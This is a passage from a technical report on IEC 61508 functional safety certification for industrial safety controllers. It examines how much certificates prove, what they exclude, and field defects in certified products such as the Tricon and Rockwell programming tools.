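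The bound is pessimistic. Bloomfield and Guerra say it is often within a factor of three to ten of the true value but can be much further off. It also assumes, generously, that the manufacturer notices every failure, corrects the cause immediately and introduces no new faults, and that the plant keeps using the software in the same way. If a fault causes five failures on average before the manufacturer corrects it, the required operating time is five times as long.

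Code size has the same effect. With the process in the table, a program of 50,000 lines has about 50 coding faults. After 3.7 million hours, the MTBF guaranteed by the bound is only 200,000 hours instead of one million. Guerra and Hinde object that the choice of verification techniques in IEC 61508 does not depend on the number of lines or the complexity of the architecture. Two controllers can therefore receive the same SC 3 grade for following the same process, even if one has five times as much code. A very simple device may be adequately safe after less work than the standard requires, but its maker cannot obtain a certificate on that basis.

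For a very small program, the expected number of dangerous faults may be below one. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate the worst-case chance that software will run without failure for as long again as it has already run. The chance is 24 per cent with five faults, 75 per cent with one fault, and 97.5 per cent with a one in ten chance of a single fault. A manufacturer that keeps the safety-related part of its code so small that it probably has no faults gains much more than one that reduces 50 faults to 40.

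### Evidence on whether the standards work

The barrier model would support the buyer's inference if someone had measured how many faults the techniques in IEC 61508 remove. But Guerra and Hinde know of no evidence linking the techniques a standard requires to the reliability it is meant to ensure.

Fenton and Neil (1998) proposed in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* that a standard should help developers work economically, let assessors judge compliance objectively and give users some assurance of safety. They found no evidence that existing standards were effective by these criteria. In May 2014 a workshop considered how researchers could test such standards. Its organisers, Graydon and Holloway of NASA, concluded in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015) that little is known about whether the standards work.

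Aviation and other industries that follow software standards have excellent safety records, which are often cited as evidence that the standards work. Graydon and Holloway reply that careful developers might build safe software with or without a standard. Accidents are also too rare for most comparisons, assessors differ in strictness, and companies keep their fault records confidential. The workshop produced proposals for studies, not results. The standards may well reduce faults, but nobody has shown by how much.

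In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019), Short, a retired signalling engineer, attempted an estimate from railway signalling, where many programmable systems are claimed to meet SIL 4. Short collected published figures for on-board train control units and four types of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from giving trains conflicting routes. Together, these systems had run for about 710 million hours without a known accident caused by an unsafe failure. To be cautious, Short assumed one accident, which gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

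SIL 4 limits unsafe failures, however, and most of these cause no accident. Britain had about one accident for every 500 potentially dangerous cases in which a train passed a red signal. Short assumed a similar ratio for signalling, from 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, and estimated 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour. This is the range for SIL 2, whereas SIL 4 requires 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. The estimate is an upper limit based on incomplete data. With plausible guesses for the equipment missing from the count, it fell to 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4. Railway operators and suppliers probably have the records to settle the question but do not publish them.

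Some engineers object to the standard itself. In the same mailing-list discussion as Ladkin, Morgan (2018) quotes the British software engineer Martyn Thomas, who calls IEC 61508 "illogical, unscientific, and irredeemable". Thomas blames a committee process that industry dominates because few others can afford to take part.

### Adelard's reassessments

Adelard has examined devices that other organisations had already certified. Guerra and Hinde report finding significant weaknesses in the development of systems with IEC 61508 certificates for SIL 3. They also quote Rosemount, an American manufacturer of pressure and temperature transmitters, calling Adelard's assessment one of the most rigorous it had ever experienced. Adelard had asked for proof that Rosemount followed its processes and that they worked, and had studied how its engineers wrote the firmware. Guerra and Hinde say that manufacturers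 of certified devices typically respond this way, which suggests to them that certifiers often check compliance without looking for a device's weaknesses.

Guerra and Hinde report their experience as assessors, but do not say how many certified devices Adelard examined, how many had weaknesses or who had certified them. They also have a commercial interest, since Adelard sells the additional assessment. A weakness in development does not prove that the finished program contains a dangerous fault. Still, their experience shows that a SIL 3 certificate does not guarantee that a second competent assessor would accept the development process.

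### The case for examining the process

Reviewing the process can reveal a missing test or, as with the Tricon, contradictory documents. The manufacturer can then correct these problems before anyone installs the product.

Certifiers also see material that buyers rarely see. As Guerra and Hinde explain, manufacturers sell their devices as black boxes and regard the software as valuable intellectual property. A nuclear operator that wants a handful of sensors has little power to demand the source code. A certifier can examine it once for all the customers.

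A standard may also help even if it does not predict failure rates well. Graydon and Holloway suggest that it may teach developers good practice, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give certifiers leverage to insist on a safer design. Developers who expect an outside audit may also work more carefully. These explanations are plausible and support requiring an assessment, but a plant designer cannot use them to estimate a failure rate.

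Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a more ambitious defence. They propose that a good assessment should give confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If p is the probability that it has none, and q is the probability that faulty software fails on any one demand, the chance of surviving n demands is:

P(survival) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

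The result never falls below p, however large n becomes. With p = 0.95, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the software will never fail dangerously. Failure-free operation adds confidence that the software will keep working safely even if it has a fault. Rushby and colleagues calculate that if p is above 0.9 and the software has already survived at least a tenth of the total demands under consideration, the prediction stays well above p. A manufacturer can therefore start with a few units and extend its prediction as experience accumulates.

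This theory explains how examining documents could justify a claim about failures. It depends on the value of p, but Rushby and colleagues had no measured value. They proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, or by counting systems that had run for years without failing. They developed the theory mainly for aircraft software. To apply it to safety PLCs, a certifier would have to estimate p, which IEC 61508 does not require.

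### Evidence about behaviour

Assessors can instead examine what the finished software does, but each method has limits. Tests show only how the program responds to the inputs the testers chose. Static analysis can find certain types of error throughout the code, such as a division by zero, but it cannot establish whether 25 bar is the right pressure limit. A formal proof covers every possible input, but it shows only that the program matches its specification, which may be wrong.

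Testing is more informative for functions that act rarely. For these functions, SIL 3 requires fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 simulated demands without a failure would show this with 95 per cent confidence, and at ten minutes each they would take three weeks. The test engineers would have to choose demands that resemble real emergencies in type and frequency, which is difficult for a general-purpose controller whose future use they do not know. The software should account for only a small part of the failure probability allowed for the whole function, so the engineers would need several times as many tests.

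Guerra and Hinde recommend combining three kinds of evidence: compliance with a standard, direct evidence that the device has the properties the plant needs, and a search for vulnerabilities. The process review helps direct the tests. If the assessor finds that the developers reviewed the communication code poorly, for example, the testers can concentrate on that code. If an old device's development records have disappeared, more evidence about its behaviour can partly compensate for the missing records.

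The nuclear industry treats certificates as one input among several. Guerra and Hinde report that practice varies between countries, but nuclear users rarely accept third-party certification of commercial products at the highest integrity levels. The operator also has to show that the device suits its application. Some nuclear functions, for instance, cannot use a device that shuts down whenever it detects a fault, because the plant needs it to keep working. Guerra and Hinde think direct evidence about behaviour may sometimes be enough where the integrity requirement is lower.

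### Proven in use

A manufacturer may also argue that its software has already worked for years. IEC 61508 calls such software "proven in use". The table shows how much failure-free operation it takes to support a claim for continuously acting functions, assuming a constant failure rate:

| Level | Maximum dangerous failures per hour | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
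| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives the same hours for SIL 1 and SIL 2 but pairs them with confidence levels of 90 and 95 per cent, which are lower than the hours support.

The hours count only if the software also receives the same inputs as often in the new application as in the old one, and if the manufacturer noticed every failure. Ladkin illustrates this with an invented temperature sensor that has run for half a million hours without a failure. Its manufacturer replaces some obsolete chips and sells the sensor to a plant that gets extremely hot every day. The new chips report errors more often in the heat, sometimes four at once, and the error log overflows. The sensor now fails about every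 two weeks, although SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in about eleven years.

In the old plants, extreme heat always led to a shutdown, and the restart cleared the log. The half million hours therefore contained almost no information about the conditions in the new plant. An assessor could still have accepted the claim, because Part 3 of the standard requires only "sufficiently similar" use. When the manufacturer corrects the fault, it creates a new version of the software with no operating history.

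A 2016 IEC technical specification restricts the claim to existing software for SIL 1 and SIL 2. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, criticise the standard's own statistical guidance as sparse and sometimes misleading. For SIL 3, a manufacturer would need complete failure records for 30 million hours of operation on a single version, equivalent to more than 3,400 units running for a year. Few industrial products have that many units running unchanged for that long.

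### Certified compilers and operating systems

Manufacturers also buy certified software components, and compilers can be certified too. A compiler can introduce an error into a correct program, so IEC 61508 places requirements on development tools. These are strictest for tools, such as compilers, whose output ends up in the product. A compiler's certificate can save users much of the work of justifying the tool, but it does not reveal errors in the programs they write.

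An operating system is harder to assess because it runs inside the product and shares the processor and memory with the safety program. Linux is the hardest case. Thousands of people developed it without following IEC 61508, so a manufacturer cannot produce the usual development records. It is also very large. At one fault per 1,000 lines, a version with a million lines would contain 1,000 faults, and under the worst-case bound it would need 370 million hours of operation to show an MTBF of one million hours. Linux has run for far longer than that, but across many versions, with different inputs and incomplete failure records.

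Two companies nevertheless obtained favourable assessments from exida in 2025. In May, Red Hat announced that its Linux-based operating system for vehicles had been certified to integrity level B, on a scale from A to D, under ISO 26262, the car industry's counterpart to IEC 61508. The certification initially covers one Renesas processor, with others to follow, and customers receive a list of assumptions they must observe. Much of the safety argument concerns freedom from interference, which means that a fault in the navigation or entertainment software cannot disturb a safety function. Red Hat describes the method as a novel approach to existing complex open source software. The company had earlier obtained a certificate for one component, the Linux mathematics library.

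The British company Codethink made a stronger claim for its version of Linux, CTRL OS. In a report of 18 April, exida (2025) assessed CTRL OS against IEC 61508 for SIL 3. Codethink (2025) published the report and announced that exida had validated Codethink's argument for using CTRL OS in systems up to SIL 3 and level D of ISO 26262. eeNews Europe's *First baseline safety assessment for ASIL D Linux* adds that exida had previously certified the development toolchain to ISO 26262. According to Codethink, by March 2026 exida had also positively assessed the Trustable Software Framework, the open source method Codethink uses to organise its evidence.

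The announcement puzzled some specialists. In *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* (2025), a message to the same mailing list, Ladkin asked what CTRL OS was supposed to be suitable for. A SIL applies to a complete safety function, and an operating system has no safety function until somebody builds a product with it. According to a reply, exida considers CTRL OS a safety mechanism with very high diagnostic coverage. This claim is more specific, but a product designer still has to know which faults CTRL OS detects and what happens after it detects one.

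Thomas (2025) asked whether most of an SC 3 assessment of an operating system could be reused for a different safety function. The commercial value of certified components depends on the answer. The new product's assessor can probably reuse findings about version control, reviews and the behaviour of individual operating system services. They have to re-examine timing, memory use and fault response, because these depend on the processor, the configuration and the other programs running beside the safety function.

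## What a certificate covers and what it excludes

Buyers of a safety controller usually receive a certificate of one or two pages and seldom see the assessor's working papers. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/EZ 105.06/06* (2006), which resulted from the Tricon assessment described earlier, is fairly typical, and nearly every line limits its scope.

### The Tricon certificate, line by line

The opening lines identify the product as the Tricon, version 10.2.1, from Triconex in Irvine, California. TÜV Rheinland had approved versions 9.6 and 10 separately.

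The Tricon has a two-out-of-three architecture with diagnostics and runs in either "3-2-1-0" or "3-2-0" mode. In both modes, if one of its three channels fails, the controller continues on the other two. If a second channel fails, the controller shuts down in 3-2-0 mode, but in 3-2-1-0 mode it continues on the last channel, with no other channel to check the result. TÜV Rheinland approved both modes and left the choice to the user.

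The intended applications are process control, burner management, fire and gas protection and emergency shutdown, provided that the safe state is with the outputs de-energised (off). The gas vessel in the earlier example qualifies because cutting the current closes its shut-off valve. A reactor cooling pump does not qualify if it stops when the controller's output turns off.

The certificate also allows functions that act by switching an output on, but only for fire and gas protection. Water sprays are a common reason for this exception. The controller has to supply current to open the water valve, so that a broken wire does not drench the plant. However, this means a dead controller cannot start the spray. According to the test report, a controller in this kind of service responds to a fault by switching its outputs off or holding their last state. It also raises an alarm, which someone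 then has to act on.

The list of standards starts with the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2003 edition of IEC 61511. The others deal with electrical interference, furnaces, boilers, fire alarms and general requirements for programmable controllers, and none of the standards on the list deals with security.

Based on the test report, TÜV Rheinland finds the Tricon "suitable for safety related applications up to SIL 3", but does not state that a safety function that uses a Tricon reaches SIL 3.

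Under "specific requirements", TÜV Rheinland requires users to consider the test report, the safety manual, the user manual and the current official list of documents, modules and software. It also makes the test report an integral part of the certificate, so the certificate page alone is incomplete.

The most important limit is that the approval addresses only the IEC 61508 requirements for designing the controller. TÜV Rheinland states in that report that the requirements for specification, planning, operation, maintenance, validation and modification "need to be fulfilled by the end-user of the system".

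### Newer certificates

TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/EL 161.18/25* (2025) covers the K-Safe, a shutdown and fire protection controller from the Norwegian company Kongsberg Maritime. exida's *Certificate FRS 091023 C001* (2021) covers the DeltaV SIS. The two certifiers have chosen different amounts of detail:

| | Tricon (TÜV Rheinland, 2006) | K-Safe (TÜV Rheinland, 2025) | DeltaV SIS (exida, 2021) |
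|---|---|---|---|
| Edition of IEC 61508 | 2000 | 2010 | 2010 |
| Claim | Suitable up to SIL 3 | SC 3 and SIL 3 | SC 3; SIL 3 without redundancy |
| Failure rates | None | None | For the common electronics and each type of channel |
| Product versions | In the official list | In a revision list | Not on the certificate |
| Documents the user needs | Test report, two manuals, official list | Installation and operating manuals | Assessment report, safety manual |
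| Date limit | None | Valid until 14 February 2030 | Surveillance audit due 1 February 2024 |

The Tricon certificate has no systematic capability (SC) grade because the IEC committee introduced the concept only in the 2010 edition. TÜV Rheinland also names its accreditation on its newer certificate and notes that the accreditation is valid only for the scope in its annex.

The wording about other standards has become more careful. The K-Safe "complies" with IEC 61508, but TÜV Rheinland only "reviewed" it in reference to IEC 61511 and two fire alarm standards. The review covered only a single clause of one of these, the American NFPA 72, so a brochure that listed NFPA 72 among the product's certifications would overstate what TÜV Rheinland did.

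The audit date on the DeltaV SIS certificate has passed. A buyer with this copy needs a newer one to find out whether exida is still checking the product.

### A SIL 3 controller in a SIL 1 function

exida calls the DeltaV SIS "SIL 3 capable", which, exida explains, means that designers can use the product in functions up to SIL 3. On the certificate, exida adds that the designer must verify the SIL of the entire function by calculation, using the failure rates of all its devices, the redundancy, the proof tests and the repair time.

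The following example shows why. It uses illustrative rates and assumes that technicians test all the devices once a year and that the controller is suitable for SIL 3.

| Device | Dangerous undetected failures per hour | PFDavg | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0013 | 13% |
| Safety PLC | | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Valve | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 | 86% |
| Whole function | | 0.0102 | |

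SIL 2 requires a PFDavg below 0.01, so this function reaches only SIL 1. A better controller would hardly help. With the failure rates on exida's certificate, a DeltaV SIS tested yearly has a PFDavg of about 0.000013, and using one would lower the total only from 0.0102 to 0.0101. Even if the controller and the valve never failed, the sensor alone would keep the function from reaching SIL 3.

Testing all three devices every six months would halve the total and bring the function into SIL 2. To reach SIL 3, the designer could install two sensors and two valves, so that either device of each pair is enough. The PFDavg of such a pair is approximately:

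PFDavg ≈ (λDU × T)² / 3 + β × λDU × T / 2

Here β is the share of failures that have a common cause and disable both devices. With yearly tests and a β of 10 per cent, the total is about 0.0012, which is too high for SIL 3. With a β of 5 per cent it is about 0.0007, which meets SIL 3. The Tricon calculations assumed 1 per cent for the controller's own channels, but that figure does not apply to two valves in the same dirty gas. The plant's designer has to estimate β for the field devices.

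The redundancy rules and the systematic capability limit also apply, although many people check only PFDavg, as exida notes in the recorded webinar *How a SIF Achieves Its SIL Target* (2025).

Other certifiers print similar warnings. Sira Certification Service (2025), part of CSA Group, reissued a certificate for a device from Emerson's TopWorx range. The device may be used up to SIL 2 as a controller and up to SIL 3 as an indicator, but the certificate "does not waive the need for further functional safety verification" of the complete system.

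### What the certifier leaves to others

According to the 61508 Association, choosing a device for a safety function requires knowing the device's failure data, the rest of the safety system, the process and its surroundings, and the resources for testing and maintenance. The manufacturer typically knows only the device. A certifier working from the manufacturer's documents knows no more about the plant, so other people have to assess the other factors.

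The plant's owner is responsible for the hazard analysis and the specification, even if a contractor does the work. For the gas vessel, somebody has to recognise that overpressure is the hazard, work out that the function needs SIL 2 and choose 25 bar as the limit. If the specified limit is wrong, a sound controller will still apply it.

The certifier assesses the controller before the user's program exists. exida defines the safety function of the DeltaV SIS as performing "the configured safety logic", which means whatever logic the user has configured. The programmers and the people who validate their work must make sure this logic is right. For the Tricon, TÜV Rheinland requires users to write their programs with version 4.1 or later of TriStation, the manufacturer's programming tool, and to follow the guidelines in two manuals. These conditions prevent some errors, but a program that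 meets them can still contain incorrect logic, such as a command to close the wrong valve.

Wiring and installation are the job of the contractor who builds the system. The DeltaV SIS can detect a broken or short-circuited wire to a switch, but only if the circuit has the right resistors. Medoff and Yozallinas describe an accessory that supplies them, with a 12-kilohm resistor in parallel to detect breaks and a 2.4-kilohm resistor in series to detect short circuits. If the installer leaves the resistors out, the plant loses a diagnostic its designer may have counted on. Rockwell Automation's *ControlLogix 5590 Functional Safety*, a manual for a controller that TÜV Rheinland has approved, makes users responsible for setting up and validating the connected sensors and actuators, for their SIL rating and for the functional test.

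The certifier's laboratory tests cover only a stated range of environmental conditions, and conditions differ from plant to plant. The system designer therefore has to find out how hot, damp or electrically noisy the equipment cabinet will be. If the conditions are outside that range, the designer has to improve them or choose another product. Failure rates can also vary within that range, so the 61508 Association wants manufacturers to state how much the rates vary, preferably based on the worst case.

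The plant's operator is responsible for maintenance and proof testing. The calculations for the Tricon assume a proof test every year and repairs within eight hours. If the plant has no spare modules and repairs take three weeks, the published result no longer applies. Technicians sometimes override a signal while they work on a running plant, which partly or wholly disables the safety function until they remove the override.

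Process Engineering's *SIL certs can seriously impair plant safety* (2008) shows how certificates can obscure this duty. When a transmitter with a "SIL 2" certificate failed at a British plant, the instrument engineer replaced it with another manufacturer's SIL 2-certified transmitter from the stores. A safety inspector later asked how the engineer had adjusted the proof-test interval. The engineer was baffled, having assumed the two certificates made the devices interchangeable. But if the replacement has three times the dangerous undetected failure rate, technicians have to test it three times as often to keep the same PFDavg.

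### Versions and configurations

The certifier also leaves it to the user to install an approved version in an approved configuration. Rockwell Automation warns that certification status depends on the product, firmware revision and system configuration. The company sells controllers that qualify for SIL 2 on their own but, according to its *Functional Safety Reference*, need a second unit, called a safety partner, for SIL 3.

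The range can be much wider than that. Medoff and Yozallinas list these limits for the DeltaV SIS in the 2018 edition of their report:

| Use | Single controller | Redundant controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Output switches off to trip | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| Output switches on to trip, and detected dangerous failures count as safe | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| Output switches on to trip, and detected dangerous failures count as dangerous | None | SIL 1 |
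| With an auxiliary relay module | SIL 2 | SIL 2 |

A single controller can drop from SIL 3 to no SIL without any change to its hardware, depending on whether its detected failures count as safe or dangerous. For an output that has to switch on to trip, exida's 2021 certificate lists 1,094 FIT of safe failures, 1,251 FIT of dangerous detected failures and 4 FIT of dangerous undetected failures in the common electronics. The safe failure fraction is 99.8 per cent if detected failures count as safe but 47 per cent if they count as dangerous, which is too low for a single complex device to qualify for any SIL.

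Detecting a failure makes the plant safer only if it leads to a protective response. When a controller finds a serious fault and switches its outputs off, a shut-off valve closes, but a water-spray valve stays shut. For the water spray, the operator has to arrange a response to the alarm, such as a quick repair or a process shutdown. Without that arrangement, the plant cannot claim any SIL for a single controller, even though the first page of the certificate lists SIL 3.

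### Security certificates

None of the three certificates in the comparison lists a security standard. Functional safety assessors mainly consider broken parts and human mistakes. An attacker can look for a combination of inputs that would almost never occur by accident, and can send the same harmful command to all three channels of a redundant controller. The manufacturer has to build in protection and correct vulnerabilities. The plant's operator has to secure the network and control who may change the program. Rockwell Automation's list of user duties includes handling passwords as part of that control.

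Manufacturers can obtain a separate certificate under IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains a product, and Part 4-2 covers the product's protections, such as checking users' identities. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate 968/CSA 1000.01/23* (2023) applies both parts to version 12 of the Tricon CX, a newer model of the Tricon from Schneider Electric, which bought Invensys in 2014.

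This controller meets security level 1, the lowest of four, which covers protection against casual or accidental misuse. The higher levels cover protection against deliberate attackers with increasing skill and resources. Security levels are independent of SILs, so a controller can be suitable for SIL 3 and still have only level 1 security. A plant that might face skilled intruders, like those in the TRITON attack described in the next section, needs further protection around the controller.

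The certificate requires users to follow the manufacturer's security guide and Schneider Electric to keep the product under its certified development process. An appendix, last revised in September 2025, lists seven software versions and the reports on each. TÜV Rheinland issued these reports in less than two years, so a plant that installs updates has to check the appendix often to make sure the certificate covers them.

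The programming tool needs its own assessment, because someone who controls the engineer's computer may be able to change the safety program. *Certificate 968/CSA 1003.01/24* gives TriStation the same security level as the controller. A third certificate covers the whole system, and TÜV Rheinland's *Revision List* for it names the Tricon CX and TriStation as mandatory components. These certificates are useful evidence about Schneider Electric's products and development process, but they do not cover a plant's firewall or a contractor's laptop.

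### Why the safety manual matters more

In the safety manual, the manufacturer has to give users the information they need for their share of the work and justify the claims made for the device. A one-page certificate can hold neither the information nor the justification, which is why a product with a certificate but no manual fails the standard. The manual may consist of several documents under other titles, but the 61508 Association says that it must be freely available to anyone who may want to use the device in a safety function. Its checklist for the contents includes:

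- each way the device can fail, with a failure rate, and whether the diagnostics detect the failure
- the procedure and maximum interval for proof tests, other maintenance, and the device's service life
- the permitted configurations and the SIL that each can support
- environmental limits, and any interfaces or functions that users must not rely on for safety
- how to report failures to the manufacturer

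For software, the manual also has to explain the safe state, the resources the program needs and the assumptions its developers made.

Such assumptions can determine whether a product is usable. In the *Process Engineering* article, an engineer on an oil terminal project describes a contractor who wanted to use a "SIL 2 certified" PLC. According to the safety manual, the SIL claim and all the reliability data were based on the PLC running 16 hours a day, five days a week. The terminal operates around the clock, so the engineer concluded that there was no usable data for the product. Senior managers angrily replied that it had a certificate.

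The assumed schedule amounts to 4,160 hours a year, against 8,760 at the terminal. If the analyst had only multiplied an hourly failure rate by too few hours, roughly doubling the PFDavg would correct the figure. But the schedule may also affect how often the start-up tests run. A controller that workers switch off every evening can run them every morning, while one at an oil terminal may run for years without a restart. Any fault that only these tests can find would stay hidden for all that time, so the engineer was right not to guess.

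The 61508 Association recommends that a certificate identify the certifier, the holder, the exact parts of the standard, the hardware and software versions, the safety functions, the highest SIL and SC, the limits of the scope and the dates. It also recommends including unique references to the safety manual and the assessment report, and a statement that the certificate alone does not contain enough information for safe use. The exida certificate gives a document number for the safety manual, but neither TÜV Rheinland certificate does. The association accepts a certificate that refers to the manual through the assessment report, but the buyer then needs the report to find out which manual applies.

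Intertek would put much more on the certificate, including failure rates, PFDavg, the safe failure fraction and the assumed test interval. The 61508 Association thinks too much technical detail could be harmful, because the figures may hold only in the best case. If a certifier prints figures, the association wants them to apply to a device without redundancy that is tested once a year. Printed figures let a buyer compare products before ordering, and exida includes a clear instruction to verify the whole function. But the association's concern is justified. For example, SIL 3, the most prominent figure for the DeltaV SIS, does not apply to every configuration.

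### Partial scopes

An accurate certificate can still mislead if it covers only part of what the buyer needs. Suppose a level sensor relies on software, but its manufacturer asks the certifier to leave out Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software. The 61508 Association says the certifier should issue a detailed report instead of a certificate, because nobody has established that the sensor complies. The same applies if the certifier examines the software and finds that it does not meet Part 3.

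Buyers therefore have to check which parts the certificate lists. The association strongly recommends that it always list Part 1, plus Part 2 for hardware and Part 3 for software. Listing all seven parts adds nothing, because the other four only support these three. The TopWorx certificate from Sira Certification Service lists only Part 2. exida's *Certificate EAS 1911145 C001*, for a valve controller, lists Parts 1 and 2. Omitting Part 3 is reasonable if the safety function uses no software, which a buyer can check in the safety manual.

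Some product standards encourage partial assessments. In *Examining the Gaps between Software Evaluation and True Functional Safety* (2026), Intertek criticises two American standards, UL 2200 and UL 6200, for accepting an evaluation to Part 3 alone. Such an evaluation relies on other engineers having already analysed the hardware under Part 2 and worked out which faults the software must detect. Under Part 3 alone, the evaluator does not have to consider a stuck memory bit or a slow clock.

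Intertek also describes a power converter whose overheating protection uses only logic gates and no software. The relevant standard, UL 1741, requires a reliability evaluation only for software, so this protection does not need one. The standard includes tests with deliberate electrical faults, but a converter passes them if it emits no flame or molten metal and its insulation holds. A converter can therefore pass even if a fault silently disables its overheating protection. Intertek sells the fuller evaluation it recommends, but the gap it describes follows from the text of the standards.

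Certificates for a company's safety management also cause confusion. TÜV Rheinland (2025) states on one published by the German manufacturer Phoenix Contact that the certificate does not imply approval of specific safety systems or product developments. It shows that the company has suitable procedures, not that its engineers followed them for a particular controller.

### Access to the report

Intertek advises buyers to always request the assessment report behind a certificate, but the 61508 Association notes that these reports are generally confidential, so buyers may not get them. TÜV Rheinland discloses what it learns in an assessment only with the customer's written consent or to meet legal and official reporting duties. The manufacturer may release the full report but needs TÜV Rheinland's approval to release an extract. This rule prevents manufacturers from publishing only the favourable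 pages, but it also gives them a reason to withhold the whole report if a few pages are sensitive.

exida's published summary reports are an exception. exida's *Safety Automation Equipment List*, a public catalogue, links to both the certificate and the assessment report for products such as the DeltaV SIS.

The engineer in *Process Engineering* complains that many manufacturers refuse to release reports, saying they contain proprietary information. That is a fair reason to withhold circuit diagrams and source code, but not failure rates or conditions of use, which belong in the safety manual. A buyer who cannot get the report should still insist on the complete manual before ordering.

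## Certified products that failed in the field

Certified safety products sometimes have defects, and most of the public evidence comes from the manufacturers. A manufacturer that discovers a fault with possible safety consequences sends its customers a notice that names the affected models and versions and explains what to do. Regulators and distributors sometimes post copies. The documented cases involve errors in programming tools, errors in the products themselves, confusion about versions, and a deliberate attack. None of the companies or authorities involved reported an injury.

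### Programming tools

Engineers write a Tricon's programs in TriStation 1131, which runs on an ordinary PC, and download them to the controller. In *Product Alert Notice #22* (2011), Invensys, which made the Tricon at the time, warned that TriStation could corrupt the list of programs that the controller runs. Some programs might then never run, and others might run twice. Invensys described this as a potential risk to people, property and the environment.

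The error came from how TriStation numbered the programs. An engineer can send the controller either the whole application ("Download All") or only the changed parts ("Download Changes"). TriStation treated a program as changed only if its content had changed, not if its number had. Removing several programs from the list and reinserting them could give them different numbers. After the next Download Changes, the numbers on the PC no longer matched those on the controller.

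Suppose program 1 monitors the pressure and program 2 monitors the temperature. An engineer removes both, edits the temperature program and reinserts them, and their numbers are swapped. TriStation sends the edited temperature program to the controller as number 1 but does not resend the unchanged pressure program. The controller now has a temperature program under each number and no pressure program. This simplified example shows how a protective function could disappear without any hardware fault. The Tricon's three channels would not help, because all three would run the same wrong list and their outputs would match.

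Version 4.6 could also corrupt the list if an engineer changed the order of the programs, tested the result on the emulator (a simulated controller) and then sent the changes to the real controller. Skipping the emulator test avoided this risk.

The error affected TriStation versions 4.0 to 4.8.0. TÜV Rheinland's 2006 report on Tricon 10.2.1 requires users to write their programs with version 4.1 or later, so until Invensys released version 4.9.0, everyone who met this condition was using a version with the error.

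Assessors could easily have missed the sequence of steps, since few testers would think to remove several programs, put them back and then download only the changes. Invensys told users to check for corruption by searching the project's history for changes to the list, and to contact technical support if they found any. This suggests that TriStation had no simple way to compare the programs on the controller with those on the PC. But an assessor could have asked for such a comparison without foreseeing this error, and I would expect a thorough review of the tool to have raised this weakness.

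The 2006 inspectors focused mainly on two new modules, so any detailed review of TriStation probably took place earlier. Invensys had another opportunity to find the error in July 2007, when it carried out a critical review of Tricon 10.2.1 together with TriStation 4.1 for its nuclear customers, according to an inspection report by the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2008). The error remained until version 4.8.0.

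Rockwell Automation's tools had a different error, which affected ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles relay circuits and that customers can use to write safety programs. Each rung has contacts, which represent conditions, and coils, which set or clear variables. Rockwell Automation's *AADvance Workbench, AAdvance-Trusted SIS Workstation, ISaGRAF, Trusted Toolset, and FlexiSafe Reset Coil* (2020) warned that if a coil clears the variable that activated the rung, the rest of the rung does not run. For example, a rung might start with an "overpressure" contact and have two branches, one that clears the overpressure signal and one that closes a valve. The valve stays open if the clearing branch comes first, but both branches work if it comes last.

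The same error occurred in five product lines, including every version of two of them, which suggests that the products share code. Rockwell Automation had already corrected it in one line, was working on three others, and did not plan to correct the discontinued FlexiSafe. Until a correction arrived, users had to make sure that the reset coil came last in every rung that had one.

The tools serve the AADvance and Trusted safety controllers, which the company markets as TÜV-certified for functions up to SIL 3. The notice does not link any certificate to particular versions of the tools. Unlike the TriStation error, this one behaves the same way every time, so a certifier that tested the programming language systematically should have found it, and a plant's own test of its program before start-up should reveal an affected rung. The TriStation error could appear when an engineer made a small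 change after the plant had passed all its tests.

Rockwell Automation also reported a problem with a tool that checks the compiler. The AADvance safety manual requires users to switch on this tool, which compares the compiled program with the original and warns of any mismatch. If an engineer ignored a warning and compiled again, AADvance Workbench checked only the parts that had changed since the last attempt, so the warning did not return even though the mismatch remained. One way to force a complete check was to erase the compiled files, but the engineer then had to download the whole program again, which briefly stopped the running application.

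### Errors in the products themselves

NRC's *Invensys Operations Management Submittal to Support License Amendment Request from PG&E* (2013) lists another Invensys notice, number 25, dated 12 October 2011. It concerns "possible spurious output transitions" on the Tricon's model 3625 output module, meaning that the outputs might switch without a command. A valve would not react to a signal interruption as short as a normal self-test, but a longer one could shut down a plant that was running normally. An output that switched on for long enough could start equipment that should be off.

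The 3625 was one of the two new modules that TÜV Rheinland approved in 2006. The title of notice 25 identifies the module but not its firmware. Invensys may have changed the firmware in the five years between the approval and the notice, so the inspectors may not have reviewed the defective version.

If they did, their methods were not ideal for finding it. Triconex's automated fault-insertion tests show how a module responds when a part breaks. A long test that records every output under varying conditions is more likely to reveal a false signal from a module with no broken parts.

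The Danish company Universal Robots has had similar problems with robot arms that can work beside people. Each robot has its own safety controller. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, TÜV Rheinland has certified all the company's current robots to ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, and their safety functions to performance level "d", which corresponds to SIL 2. One of these functions is the emergency stop. When someone presses the red button, the arm comes to a controlled stop, and then the robot cuts power to its motors.

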